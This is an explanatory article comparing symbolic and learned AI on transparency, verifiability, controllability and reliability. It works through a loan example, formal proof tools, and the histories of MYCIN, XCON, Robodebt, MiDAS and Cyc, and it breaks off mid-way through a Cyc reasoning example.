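# Symbolic and learned AI systems compared: transparency, reliability and the case for automated reasoning

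## What is being compared: written rules, learned weights and formal proof

Artificial intelligence (AI) programs fall into two broad families. A symbolic system derives its answers from facts and rules that people usually write in a formal language. A learned system's behaviour depends on numbers, called weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the outputs fit a large body of examples. Early AI researchers had high hopes for if-then rules, according to Communications of the ACM's *Neurosymbolic AI*, but the collection of rules they would have needed came to look impractically large. Neural networks, which are learned systems that pass numbers through layers of weighted sums, also disappointed in the 1980s and 1990s. They recovered once researchers had enormous datasets and far more computing power, and the large language models behind today's chatbots are neural networks.

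Language models sometimes hallucinate, meaning they state falsehoods fluently as if they were fact, and this has revived an old argument. People can presumably read, correct and prove things about rules that people wrote, the argument goes, but nobody can do the same with billions of weights. Is a symbolic system easier to understand, prove correct and control than a learned one? And does automated reasoning, which uses software to find or check proofs in formal logic, therefore offer a safer way to build AI? The answers depend largely on what "understand", "prove" and "control" mean, and a small example makes the differences easier to see.

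### One loan, decided twice

Suppose a bank writes three rules for small loans:

1. An applicant is overextended if debt payments take more than 40 per cent of income, and not otherwise.
2. If the applicant is overextended, refuse the loan.
3. If the applicant is not overextended and has missed fewer than three payments in the past two years, approve the loan.

These rules and the facts about each applicant make up the knowledge base. The inference engine is the part of the program that derives conclusions from it. An invented applicant, Ana, earns 3,000 a month, pays 1,350 of it towards debts and has missed one payment. Her debts take 45 per cent of her income, so she is overextended under rule 1, and the bank refuses her under rule 2. Working from facts to conclusions in this way is called forward chaining. The engine could also use backward chaining, which starts from the question (should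 the bank refuse Ana?) and looks for facts that would settle it.

Anyone who reads the rules can see which of them decided the case, and that Ana would have got the loan if her debt payments had been 150 lower. A careful reader will also notice that an applicant whose debts take 30 per cent of income but who has missed four payments falls under neither rule 2 nor rule 3, so the engine derives no decision. This is a kind of abstention (declining to answer instead of guessing), though the bank didn't intend it.

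Now suppose the bank trains a classifier, a learned system that sorts cases into classes, on the records of past borrowers. Logistic regression is one of the simplest types. Say that training arrives at

z = 4 − 5d − 0.6m  and  p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)),

where d is the share of income that goes to debts, m is the number of missed payments and p is the estimated probability that the applicant will repay. The bank lends when p is at least 0.8. For Ana, z is 4 − 2.25 − 0.6 = 1.15 and p is about 0.76, so the bank refuses her again. With no missed payment, though, p would rise to 0.85 and she would get the loan, whereas under the written rules a clean record would have made no difference.

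The formula shows how much debts and missed payments each count against an applicant, but nothing in it corresponds to the concept "overextended". The weight of 5 on debt comes from what happened to earlier borrowers, and nobody at the bank chose it. The formula also gives a result for every applicant. For the one with four missed payments, p is about 0.52, whether or not the records contained anybody similar.

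Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, reports that FICO, an American credit-scoring company, trains its credit models by logistic regression and cites interpretability as a motive. The models use a single weighted sum of inputs that include debt ratio, the number of late payments and the average age of the applicant's accounts. A neural network would use many layers of weighted sums, and a reader could still print out every weight but would learn very little from them.

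### Soundness, and one proof in full

An automated reasoning program starts from a set of premises and tries to derive a given conclusion from them. Its most important property is soundness, which means that every conclusion it derives is true whenever the premises are true. A program is complete if it can derive everything that follows from the premises. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Automated Reasoning* (2001, revised 2024) ranks soundness well above completeness, because an incomplete program only misses some truths, while an unsound one can derive false conclusions from true premises. Soundness does not protect against false premises, so if the bank has recorded Ana's income wrongly, a sound program can derive the wrong decision even though its reasoning is correct.

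Many reasoning programs work by refutation. They assume that the conclusion is false and show that this contradicts the premises. In the loan example, two premises are that the bank refuses every overextended applicant and that Ana is overextended. The conclusion to prove is that the bank refuses Ana. The program uses the first premise in the form "x is not overextended, or refuse x", which means the same as "if x is overextended, refuse x".

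1. not overextended(x), or refuse(x) — first premise, for any applicant x
2. overextended(Ana) — second premise
3. not refuse(Ana) — the conclusion, negated
4. not overextended(Ana) — from lines 1 and 3, with Ana in place of x
5. contradiction — from lines 2 and 4

Lines 2 and 4 cannot both be true, so the three starting statements cannot all be true. If the premises hold, line 3 must be false, and the bank refuses Ana. Lines 4 and 5 both come from one rule, resolution, which lets us infer "p or r" from "p or q" and "not q, or r". Putting Ana in place of x so that two statements match is called unification. John Alan Robinson introduced it in 1965, and he showed that resolution will eventually reach a contradiction whenever the starting statements contain one.

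Finding a proof can take a long time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy works through a problem with three premises that takes 21 steps by brute force and eight with a better search strategy, and research problems can take hundreds of thousands. For many logics, no procedure can settle every question in finite time. Many versions of Prolog, a programming language built on logic, sacrifice soundness for speed. They skip a slow check during unification, so they can derive conclusions that do not follow.

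A proof also needs a specification, the formal statement of what a system must or must not do. Swarat Chaudhuri, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, gave Communications of the ACM the example of a bank transfer, in which money that leaves one account must always appear in another. For the loans, a specification might be that the bank never lends to anyone whose debt payments exceed 40 per cent of income. Writing it down takes formalisation, the translation of ordinary language into a formal language that a reasoning program can use. This requires choices, such as whether income is measured before or after tax and whether a payment that arrives a day late counts as missed. Proving that the system meets the specification will not reveal a wrong choice. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025), an account of a large collaboration in computer-checked mathematics, makes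 the same point about theorems, noting that a correct and verified proof is mathematically meaningless if the formal statement is flawed.

### Three kinds of proving software

A SAT (short for satisfiability) solver takes a formula built from true-or-false variables with "and", "or" and "not", and looks for values that make the whole formula true. There are 2^n combinations of values for n variables, too many to try one by one when n is large, so the solver fixes the value of one variable, works out what that choice forces, and backs up when it meets a conflict. *Satisfiability Modulo Theories*, a 2011 survey by Leonardo de Moura and Nikolaj Bjørner, reported that such solvers could already handle hundreds of thousands of variables.

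An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver does the same for formulas that also contain, for instance, arithmetic. One component treats each inequality as a true-or-false variable and picks which ones hold, and another checks whether they can all hold together. To prove a claim, the user asks the solver for a case in which the claim fails. Any case it finds is a counterexample, and if none exists, the claim holds.

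In the loan specification, the written rules provably never approve an applicant with debts above 40 per cent of income. This holds for every possible applicant, including those the bank has never met. The classifier does approve such applicants, for example one with debts at 50 per cent and no missed payments, for whom p is about 0.82. Learned systems can also have provable properties, and the proof is easy here because the model is tiny. The condition p ≥ 0.8 amounts to 5d + 0.6m ≤ 2.61, so the classifier never approves anyone whose debts take more than 53 per cent of income.

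An interactive theorem prover, or proof assistant, leaves more of the work to a person, who states a theorem and builds the proof with commands called tactics. Each tactic changes what remains to be proved. *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) explains that Lean, a widely used prover, displays "No goals" when nothing remains. A small core program, the kernel, checks the finished proof against the rules of the logic.

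That kernel is a proof checker. The tactics and other automation can be elaborate or even faulty, because the kernel will reject any invalid proof they produce, as *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026) notes in describing a proof its researchers carried out in Lean. Users still have to trust the kernel. Bugs that would let it certify a falsehood are rare but do occur, according to *The Equational Theories Project*, and independently written checkers give some further assurance. Users rarely start from scratch, because they can build on Mathlib, Lean's shared library of proven mathematics, which had roughly 2 million lines when *The Shape of Math To Come* (2025) described it.

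### Transparent, verifiable, controllable, reliable

People who favour symbolic systems tend to make four separate claims for them at once, and the evidence for one may have little bearing on another.

Transparency is the degree to which a person can follow how a system reaches its outputs. Verifiability is the degree to which somebody can prove a stated property of the system for all the inputs concerned. A 2016 result shows that a symbolic system can produce a proof that is verifiable but not transparent. Using only symbolic methods, Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek had a SAT solver determine whether the whole numbers from 1 to n can be split into two groups so that neither contains three numbers with a² + b² = c². This is possible up to n = 7,824 and impossible from 7,825 on. A computer can check the 200-terabyte proof, but no person can read it. The Stanford Encyclopedia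 of Philosophy quotes the team's description of such proofs as "a giant heap of random information".

Controllability here means the degree to which people can change a chosen behaviour without changing others. (ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024) uses the word differently, for the ability of a person or other outside agent to intervene in a running system.) The bank can relax the debt limit from 40 to 45 per cent by editing one number in rule 1. In the classifier, a smaller weight on debt would raise the estimate for every applicant who has any debt.

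The advantage is real for three rules, but it weakens once the knowledge base contains default rules, which apply in most cases but have exceptions, such as "Refuse overextended applicants unless somebody guarantees the loan". In standard logic, a new statement can only add conclusions, but with default rules it can also remove them. If we add that Ana has a guarantor, her refusal no longer follows. The same happens in Prolog programs when they treat whatever they cannot prove as false. Someone who adds a rule may therefore undo a conclusion elsewhere without noticing.

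Reliability is how often a system gives right results, and how consistently it does so when tasks are repeated or reworded. Someone who has read the three loan rules still needs repayment records to find out whether the applicants they select go on to repay. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the American standards institute NIST, states that a transparent system is not necessarily accurate, but that accuracy is hard to establish for an opaque one. Transparency can even do some harm. Lipton observes that borrowers who know what goes into a credit score can improve their debt ratio by asking for higher credit limits while spending the same amount, which makes them no more likely to repay.

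### What it would mean to understand a model

Lipton's paper distinguishes three kinds of transparency. The strictest is simulatability, which means that a person could take the inputs and the model and work through every calculation in reasonable time. The loan rules and the loan formula both meet this standard. Decomposability is a weaker standard that requires each input, weight and step to have its own intuitive meaning. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. For a linear model, which adds up weighted inputs as the loan formula does, mathematicians can prove that training arrives at a single solution, but they have no such guarantee for deep neural networks.

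A post-hoc explanation accounts for an output after the model has produced it, in words or pictures or by pointing to similar past cases, and need not describe how the model works. Lipton gives the example of a game-playing program paired with a second program that learns to put the first one's strategy into words by imitating explanations from human players. These explanations may be plausible without accurately describing the first program's strategy. He adds that people also explain themselves this way, and that human brains have none of the other forms of transparency.

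Lipton doubts the common view that linear models are readable and neural networks are not. He thinks a linear model with very many inputs, an unwieldy list of rules or a deep decision tree (a branching series of questions) could be less transparent than a compact neural network simply because of its size. A linear model's individual weights can also mislead. For example, the association between vaccination and flu risk may come out positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. Linear models often match a neural network's accuracy only after people have heavily reworked the inputs, which makes the inputs themselves harder to interpret. Lipton cites his own work with colleagues on clinical records as an example.

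Lipton's argument is conceptual, and he did not test how well people read any of these models. However, he notes that the path to one answer in a decision tree can be short even when the whole tree is enormous. Similarly, a reader may be able to follow Ana's refusal without seeing the other ten thousand rules in the rule base. That may be enough for Ana, who wants the reason for one decision, but an inspector who has to vouch for the system needs to know about all of its decisions.

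### Symbolic and hand-written are different things

The loan example pairs rules with human authors and weights with data, which is common but not necessary. A program can learn a decision tree or a list of if-then rules from past cases, producing a symbolic system that nobody wrote. People also shape neural networks by choosing their layout, their training data and what training rewards. FICO's credit models combine both approaches, since people decided which facts about a borrower to use and how to group them into ranges, while the weights came from data.

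Some researchers build neurosymbolic systems, which combine a learned component with a symbolic one, but they disagree about how to do it. Asim Munawar of IBM told Communications of the ACM that using separate neural and symbolic parts that pass messages to each other is the wrong approach. He described IBM's "logical neural networks", in which the neural and symbolic parts are the same and training can produce new rules. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, saw no need for any special mechanism for symbols, arguing that people have only patterns of activity in neurons. He did want networks that can reason, and did not much mind if others called them neurosymbolic.

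## Hand-written rules in use: expert systems and automated benefit decisions, 1970s to 2023

The bank's three loan rules were invented, but people have used programs with hundreds or thousands of hand-written rules since the 1970s. The early ones were called expert systems because their rules came from specialists. One of the best documented is MYCIN, which doctors and computer scientists at Stanford University began in the early 1970s to advise on antibiotics. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, a chapter of the builders' book about the project, describes their goals for the program, which were to solve complex problems as well as an expert, be understandable to people and take in new knowledge easily. MYCIN is therefore an early test of whether written rules provide reliability, transparency and controllability together.

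### How MYCIN worked backwards

Doctors often have to treat a severe infection before the laboratory has identified the organism. MYCIN started from the goal of recommending a treatment and worked back to the information required, a method called backward chaining. Choosing a drug required the organism's identity, so the program looked up every rule that could conclude something about identity. The conditions of those rules became new goals, with rules of their own. When no rule could establish a fact, such as the result of a laboratory stain, the program asked the doctor.

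In English, rule 9 reads roughly like this: if the organism is gram-negative (a class of bacteria defined by how they take up a dye) and round, there is strong evidence, 0.8, that it is *Neisseria*. The 0.8 is a certainty factor, a number that expresses how strongly the conditions support the conclusion. The program stored its rules in the programming language LISP, using a vocabulary of about 60 building blocks. Each had an English template, so the program could translate any rule by filling in the blanks. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* traces this feature to a debugging command that displayed the current rule in LISP. The team realised that an English version would partly justify a question to the doctor who had to answer it.

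*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, includes a consultation in which MYCIN prompts the doctor to enter whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. The doctor types WHY. The program explains that the answer will help determine the organism's category and lists what it has already established, which is that the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to grow with or without oxygen. It then prints rule 37, under which an infection not caught in hospital is strong evidence (0.8 again) that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family of bacteria that includes *E. coli*. A second WHY moves up one goal, and the program prints the rule that uses the category to identify the organism. HOW works in the other direction, tracing a finding back to its source. When the doctor asks how the program established that the organism tolerates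 oxygen, it cites rule 27. When the doctor asks about the stain, it shows that the doctor supplied the result in question 11.

To answer such questions, MYCIN kept a tree of all its goals, recording the rules it had tried for each one and why any had failed. Its explanations showed the rules that had produced the advice, so they were not post-hoc in Lipton's sense.

### A blinded test, but no use on the wards

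In September 1979 the Journal of the American Medical Association (JAMA) published *Antimicrobial Selection by a Computer*, in which Yu, Fagan and colleagues tested MYCIN's advice. A doctor who did not know how the program worked chose ten difficult cases of meningitis, an infection around the brain and spinal cord, from the records of a county hospital. The team ran MYCIN on written summaries of the cases. Five specialists on the Stanford faculty, a more junior specialist, a resident and a medical student prescribed from the same summaries. The treatment each patient had actually received counted as the tenth prescription for that case.

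Eight specialists from other institutions then judged all 100 prescriptions without knowing who had written them or that one of the prescribers was a computer. A prescription counted as acceptable if the specialist thought it was either equivalent to his own choice or a reasonable alternative. The table gives the main results from the reprinted study, Yu, Fagan and colleagues' *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*.

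| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings, of 80 | Cases acceptable to most evaluators, of 10 | Cases with a treatable organism left uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Best-rated faculty specialist | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment the patients received | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Lowest-rated faculty specialist | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

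The five faculty specialists averaged 55.5 per cent. MYCIN came first, but it was only two ratings out of 80 ahead of the best specialist, so the result is better evidence that it matched the specialists than that it beat them. The evaluators also disagreed with each other. In one of the three cases where MYCIN failed to win a majority, it chose penicillin alone, as did four of the eight evaluators. The other four wanted a second drug and rejected its advice. The hospital's doctors did as well as MYCIN on two of the three measures, but partly by giving several broad-acting drugs at once. In six cases they gave two or three drugs when one or none would have been enough.

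Yu and colleagues acknowledged that ten cases is a small sample. The evaluators also judged prescriptions on paper, so the study could not show whether patients would have done better. The builders had intended to test MYCIN on hospital wards but never did, for reasons they give in *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*. A doctor would have had to find a terminal, log on and type answers to a long series of questions, many about laboratory results that other Stanford computers already held. When the machine was busy, a consultation could take 30 minutes to an hour. The builders also suspected that most doctors were satisfied with their own choice of antibiotics and would see little reason to consult MYCIN. In addition, two of the specialists who supplied medical knowledge were leaving Stanford, and money for extending the rules was hard to find.

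Active work on MYCIN stopped in 1978. Within five years its rules were badly out of date, mainly because a new group of antibiotics had changed how doctors treated common infections. In a survey that MYCIN's builders began in 1980, doctors said the most important requirement for an advice-giving program was that it could explain its reasoning. MYCIN could do that and still went unused, so explanation may have been necessary for acceptance but was clearly not sufficient.

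### What a complete trace left out

William Clancey, who had worked on MYCIN's explanations and evaluation, tried to use its rules in a program called GUIDON to teach medical students what the specialists knew. He was surprised by how little the explanations helped the students. His 1983 article on why this happened appears in the book by MYCIN's builders as *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*.

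His best-known example is a short rule: if the patient is less than eight years old, do not prescribe tetracycline. A student who asked why MYCIN had avoided the drug would see this rule but not the reason for it. Tetracycline settles in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth, and people don't want black teeth. Because the knowledge base contained none of this, MYCIN could list every step it had taken but could not justify any of them.

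The omission matters beyond teaching because someone who understands the reason for a rule can tell when to break it. If a child has a dangerous infection that only tetracycline will cure, a doctor may decide that stained teeth are the lesser harm, but the rule doesn't mention this trade-off.

Clancey also found that the order of a rule's conditions could contain unstated knowledge. One rule checks that the patient is over 17 before checking whether the patient is an alcoholic. This order keeps the program from asking about drinking when the patient is a child, but nothing in the rule records that purpose. At other points the order of questions had no medical purpose, because MYCIN tried the rules for a goal in numerical order, which was the order in which people had entered them. It could ask about alcoholism before steroids because the alcoholism rule was number 535 and the steroid rule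 number 543. A trace shows the sequence of questions accurately, but a student could easily mistake that sequence for a doctor's strategy.

Even the certainty factors were harder to interpret than they looked. Clancey reports that in rules about causes they generally combined how probable a diagnosis was with how serious it would be to miss it, so a reader cannot recover either judgement from a single number such as 0.4. *Major Lessons from This Work*, the closing chapter of the book, adds that the same if-then form could express a definition (all *E. coli* are gram-negative rods), a cause (streptomycin can cause deafness) or a mere statistical association, and the program could not distinguish between them.

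Clancey observed that doctors, too, very often couldn't explain why the rules they followed were correct, or came up with tentative justifications only slowly. He didn't think a good diagnostic program should reason from first principles, since experts solve ordinary cases faster without doing so. Instead, he proposed storing the reasons separately from the rules. A demonstration program restated the facts behind MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis as steps in the course of an infection. For example, it explained that alcoholism lets organisms pass from the throat to the lungs and also weakens the patient's defences. This suggests that symbolic systems can hold better explanations than MYCIN's, but someone has to write them, and the advice was just as good without them.

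### Names that only people understand

AI researcher Drew McDermott had already warned of a related mistake in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976). Programmers like to give parts of their programs names such as UNDERSTAND or GOAL. McDermott objects that a researcher who calls a program's main loop UNDERSTAND is "merely begging the question", in a passage that *Wishful Mnemonics* (2023) quotes by way of the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell. The researcher is assuming what they ought to show, and may mislead themselves more than anyone else. McDermott suggested calling the loop G0034 instead and seeing whether anybody could still be convinced that it implemented some part of understanding.

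Suppose we replace the words in MYCIN's rule 9 with codes, so that it reads "if G0007 of G0001 is G0012 and G0008 of G0001 is G0015, conclude that G0009 of G0001 is G0040, with strength 0.8". If the programmers make the same substitutions everywhere, the inference engine will still derive the same conclusions, but the doctor won't understand them. The original rule's medical meaning comes largely from the reader's own knowledge of stains and bacteria. Clancey noted, for instance, that MYCIN's knowledge base never stated that *E. coli* is a bacterium.

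Clancey admits in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993) that he made this mistake. As a young member of the project, he had labelled his printout of the rules "What Mycin Knows". He later thought a more accurate label would have described them as the team's representations of what three named doctors knew.

Labels are still useful. A specialist can check the English version of Rule 9 against medical knowledge, which nobody could do with the coded version. However, that check depends on the label matching what the program does with the symbol, and Clancey found a case where the two no longer matched. MYCIN used the term "significance" for cultures, and as people added rules, its meaning grew to cover both evidence of infection and the absence of contamination. The program still performed correctly, but its rules became harder to understand and modify. In the 2020s,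 people again disputed whether labels would help anyone read a much larger symbolic system.

### XCON and the cost of keeping rules up to date

The best evidence on maintenance comes from R1, later called XCON, a rule-based program that did enter daily use. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University wrote it for Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), an American computer maker that built its VAX computers to order. Customers' orders could be incomplete or include incompatible parts, and DEC had failed to automate the checking with a conventional program. R1 worked out which parts to add or substitute and drew diagrams of how the 90 or so components of a typical system fitted together. According to McDermott's *The Formative Years*, DEC's manufacturing staff had used it regularly since January 1980.

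R1/XCon was a commercial success. *Configuration with R1/XCon*, a set of lecture notes from Middlesex University, reports that the system had processed 80,000 orders by 1986 with 95 to 98 per cent accuracy, and that it saved 25 million dollars a year.

The first version that DEC received had about 750 rules. Seven years later there were 6,200, and about half of them changed every year, or about 60 a week, as the product range changed. The program still worked satisfactorily, but it became increasingly hard to change, and DEC eventually developed a new rule language, RIME, for writing its successor.

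Changing XCON's rules could be difficult, even though each one was readable, because running one rule affected which rules could run next. XCON used forward chaining. It kept a description of the half-finished configuration in working memory and ran a rule whose conditions matched that description, and the rule then altered the description. An edit to one rule could therefore change the effects of others. In an invented example, a cabinet has one wide slot and one narrow slot, and the order includes a disk controller that fits only the wide one. One existing rule puts the controller in a free wide slot, and another adds a second cabinet whenever a part has nowhere to go. An engineer then adds a third rule that puts a network card in the first free slot. The card would fit either slot, but the new rule happens to run first and uses the wide one. The controller then has nowhere to go, so the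 program adds a second cabinet while the narrow slot stays empty.

The engineer did not change the rule about cabinets, and each of the three rules sounds reasonable on its own. To foresee the problem, the engineer would have to know every rule that depends on free slots and the order they run in, which is difficult with 6,200 rules.

MYCIN's team had expected the opposite. *Major Lessons from This Work* describes the rules as chunks of knowledge that people could understand or modify independently, and credits this modularity with part of the program's success. Clancey wrote in 1993 that by the late 1970s he and a colleague were already moving away from that view, because people had to design and maintain a knowledge base as a whole. When the team reorganised MYCIN's rules for a later system, NEOMYCIN, they spent many hours consulting the people who had written the rules to recover what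 the rules were for. XCON's history suggests that the consequences of an edit get harder to predict as the number of rules grows.

### The knowledge-acquisition bottleneck and brittleness

Expert systems also faced what researchers came to call the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck. Turning what specialists know into rules is slow, which limits how large and how current a knowledge base can be. Specialists are not used to analysing their own reasoning, so MYCIN's builders got little from general questions and worked through particular difficult cases instead. At each meeting they showed the doctors what followed from the rules collected so far. The meningitis rules also drew on published case series and hundreds of medical records from three hospitals. DEC found that to keep running the program it had received from the university, it needed staff trained in both knowledge acquisition and expert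 systems.

Clancey came to think that he and his colleagues had been building new models of medicine, because they had to invent concepts and causal relations that nobody had put in that form before. He rejected the idea, suggested by the word "acquisition", that the knowledge already exists in an expert's head and only needs to be written down. If he was right, better interviewing could never have removed the bottleneck, because much of the work was closer to research than to transcription. A learned system avoids part of this labour, although people still have to gather the data.

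Brittleness is a program's tendency to fail abruptly on cases its authors did not foresee. Clancey illustrates it with a fungal meningitis that normally affects people who have been in California's San Joaquin Valley. One year, unusual winds carried the organism to the San Francisco Bay Area, and people who had not been to the valley caught the disease. Clancey writes that such an outbreak "violates all the rules". A doctor who knows how the disease spreads can work out what happened, but a program that has only the usual associations between findings and diagnoses cannot.

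MYCIN's builders recognised the limit and recommended their method for problems with a fixed vocabulary and a list of possible answers that people could write down in advance. MYCIN's list had 120 organisms. Others hoped to overcome brittleness by giving programs the general knowledge that people fall back on, and in 1984 the Cyc project began writing that knowledge down.

### Robodebt: a readable rule with a false premise

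Government benefits programs are rarely called expert systems, but they also apply rules that people wrote. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which the Department of Human Services ran from July 2015 to November 2019, was meant to recover overpaid benefits from as far back as the 2010–11 financial year. It compared the income that people had reported while on benefits with tax records. When the two disagreed, the department required the person to go online and explain. If no satisfactory explanation came, it used income averaging, which meant spreading the employer's declared total evenly over the fortnights in the period under review, according to a passage from the public inquiry reposted by Self-Employed Australia.

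Suppose someone earns 2,000 dollars in each of 13 fortnights and nothing in the other 13. The program divides their annual total of 26,000 dollars by 26 and uses the result, 1,000 dollars, as their income for every fortnight, even though they did not earn that amount in any of them.

To see how this creates a debt, we need a benefit rule. Say that the full benefit is 600 dollars a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above 200 (these figures are invented). For earnings y between 200 and 1,400 dollars, the benefit is

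B(y) = 600 − 0.5(y − 200).

The benefit stays at 600 dollars for fortnightly earnings below 200 dollars and is zero for earnings above 1,400. The person claims only in the 13 fortnights without work, truthfully reports no earnings and correctly receives 600 dollars each time. The program instead uses average earnings of 1,000 dollars a fortnight, for which the entitlement is B(1,000) = 200 dollars. It calculates an overpayment of 400 dollars in each of the 13 fortnights and raises a debt of 5,200 dollars, although the person owes nothing.

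The same calculation would be right for someone who actually earned 1,000 dollars every fortnight. Peter Whiteford, a social policy expert who wrote a report for the inquiry, explained in *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, published in The Conversation, that the method effectively assumed steady earnings all year. That is unlikely for people without regular full-time work, especially students, whose academic year does not coincide with the tax year. The steps were correct but started from a false premise, so they led to a false conclusion, as they do when the bank records Ana's income wrongly.

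The Robodebt scheme raised 1.73 billion Australian dollars in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. The New Daily (2023) reports that the government wrongfully recovered more than 750 million dollars from 381,000 people, a smaller figure because not everyone paid. The Prime Minister of Australia's statement on the final report refers to more than 500,000 victims and quotes the inquiry's finding that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal".

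Anyone could understand the rule, which helped people find the fault. The summary by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme records that the scheme was already under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, about a year and a half after it started. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that a tribunal rejected income averaging in numerous individual cases. A person with payslips could show exactly which step was wrong, which would probably have been much harder to do with the output of a neural network.

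The scheme ran for almost three more years after the fault was found. People accused of owing money had to correct the errors themselves, and some could not respond to the letters because of disability or distress. In November 2019 the government announced that it would no longer raise debts from averaged income alone, and the Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful that year. In 2020 the government agreed to a settlement of 1.2 billion dollars and decided to reduce all debts based on averaging to zero. The inquiry, a Royal Commission under the former judge Catherine Holmes, did not start until August 2022 and reported in July 2023. It heard that officials had ignored serious questions and advice about whether the scheme was legal.

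Once the government decided to change the rule, it could remove the fault from every future debt at once. Supporters of symbolic systems have this kind of control in mind, but Robodebt shows that it does little good when the people who hold it don't want to use it.

### MiDAS: fraud findings without reasons

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to decide whether people qualified for unemployment benefits and whether they had committed fraud. It ran without human backup from 1 October 2013 to 7 August 2015, according to Government Technology, and processed cases dating back to 2007. Some of the people accused of fraud as a result faced fines of tens of thousands of dollars.

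The system flagged 53,633 cases of fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that the state re-examined some of these cases and found the system wrong 93 per cent of the time. This figure applies to cases that the computer had decided (Associated Press, 2017). The agency acknowledged that it had falsely accused about 20,000 people through such decisions.

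About 28,000 further findings had involved some human judgement. According to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's 2017 progress report on its fraud reviews, staff had reversed about 47.5 per cent of those they had reviewed that year. Findings that involved human judgement seem to have had fewer errors, but almost half of those reviewed were still wrong, and the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways. When the full review ended in August 2017, the state had examined more than 62,000 cases, reversed about 44,000, or roughly 70 per cent, and was refunding 20.8 million dollars, according to WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017).

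Unlike Robodebt's critics, the people whom MiDAS accused had little information they could use to challenge it. FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) reports that a state audit of April 2016 found that the agency needed to explain its accusations better. According to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017), inadequate notices in 2014 prevented people from appealing in time. Programmers may have been able to read the rules, but that did not help claimants who never received a reason. MYCIN's explanations had gaps, but it did print the rule when a user typed WHY.

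Counts of wrong outcomes revealed the scale of the problem. An audit in February 2016 found that the fraud finding had been upheld in only 8 per cent of appeals, and the 93 per cent figure followed that December, more than three years after the system had started. Appeals are not a random sample, since innocent people have more reason to appeal, but a rate that low was a strong sign of error. The same check would have worked on a learned system, because it requires only the decisions and the results of checking them.

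MiDAS also proved brittle later, during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the federal CARES Act created new kinds of unemployment claim with their own conditions. In response to a fraud audit, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2023) explained that nobody had programmed MiDAS to rule on intentional misrepresentation about issues unique to those claims. If a claimant had submitted false documents to qualify for the pandemic programme, the system could not find fraud on that ground or penalise the resulting overpayment.

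## Cyc and the attempt to write down common sense, 1984 to 2025

Expert systems were brittle partly because they contained no knowledge outside their speciality. Douglas Lenat, an American computer scientist, wanted to write down the missing general knowledge once, in a form that any program could use. He launched the Cyc project in 1984 and directed it for the rest of his life. Most of this knowledge is too obvious for people to mention, for example that nobody can be in two places at once, or that uncovered things left outside get wet when it rains.

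*CYC* (Lenat, 1995) reported that about a hundred person-years of work had produced roughly a million hand-written axioms, statements the program takes as given. *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) put the total at tens of millions of assertions and 2,000 person-years. It describes how Cyc works and argues that language models need something like it. Gary Marcus has long argued for combining neural networks with symbolic AI.

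### How an axiom got into the knowledge base

Cyc's ontologists, the staff who chose its concepts and wrote its axioms, searched random pieces of text for places where the writer relied on the reader's common sense. One example is "The horse was led into the barn while its head was still wet." Readers know that "its" refers to the horse, and that it would refer to the barn if "roof" replaced "head". An ontologist would note that horses have heads and that barns have roofs but not heads.

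The ontologist then made each note as general as possible while keeping it true in most cases. "Horses have heads" became "animals have heads". "Different horses don't share a leg" became "different physical objects don't share physical parts". Generalizing beyond physical parts would have been a mistake, because different objects often share an owner or a country of origin. A software tool helped the ontologist move up from "horse" to "physical object" and from "leg" to "physical part".

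Cyc's ontologists saved a great deal of work by generalising. Stating that no moose is a mouse, and doing the same for every other pair among the 10,000 most common kinds of living thing, would take tens of millions of axioms. The ontologists instead linked Cyc to the biological classification of species and added one rule: assume that two groups have no members in common unless one is a subgroup of the other.

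The ontologist wrote the axiom in CycL, Cyc's formal language, and another tool looked for existing axioms that seemed to contradict it. A conflict often meant that the two statements held in different contexts, such as different years. Cyc has about 10,000 named contexts, which it calls microtheories. For example, there can be Jedi in the Star Wars context and none in the real-world context without contradiction. Contexts also keep axioms short, since those in a context for 2023 don't have to begin with "in the year 2023". However, if one context contains a fact and another contains a rule that applies to it, the program needs further rules to determine where the conclusion holds.

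People checked every axiom by hand before adding it to Cyc, and hiring more people did not solve the problem of scale. Lenat and Marcus report that larger teams generally got less done in total, partly because their work was less coherent.

### Is the parent smiling?

Lenat and Marcus illustrate Cyc's reasoning with a person who sees their daughter take her first step. Is that person smiling? The program has a formal description of the scene, which includes the fact that the daughter has never walked before, and six axioms:

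1. People love their children.
2. Learning of a significant accomplishment by someone you love makes you happy.
3. When something makes you happy, you smile.
4. Taking one's first step is a significant accomplishment.
5. If you see an event, you know who is acting and what they are doing.
6. A person's daughter is one of their children.

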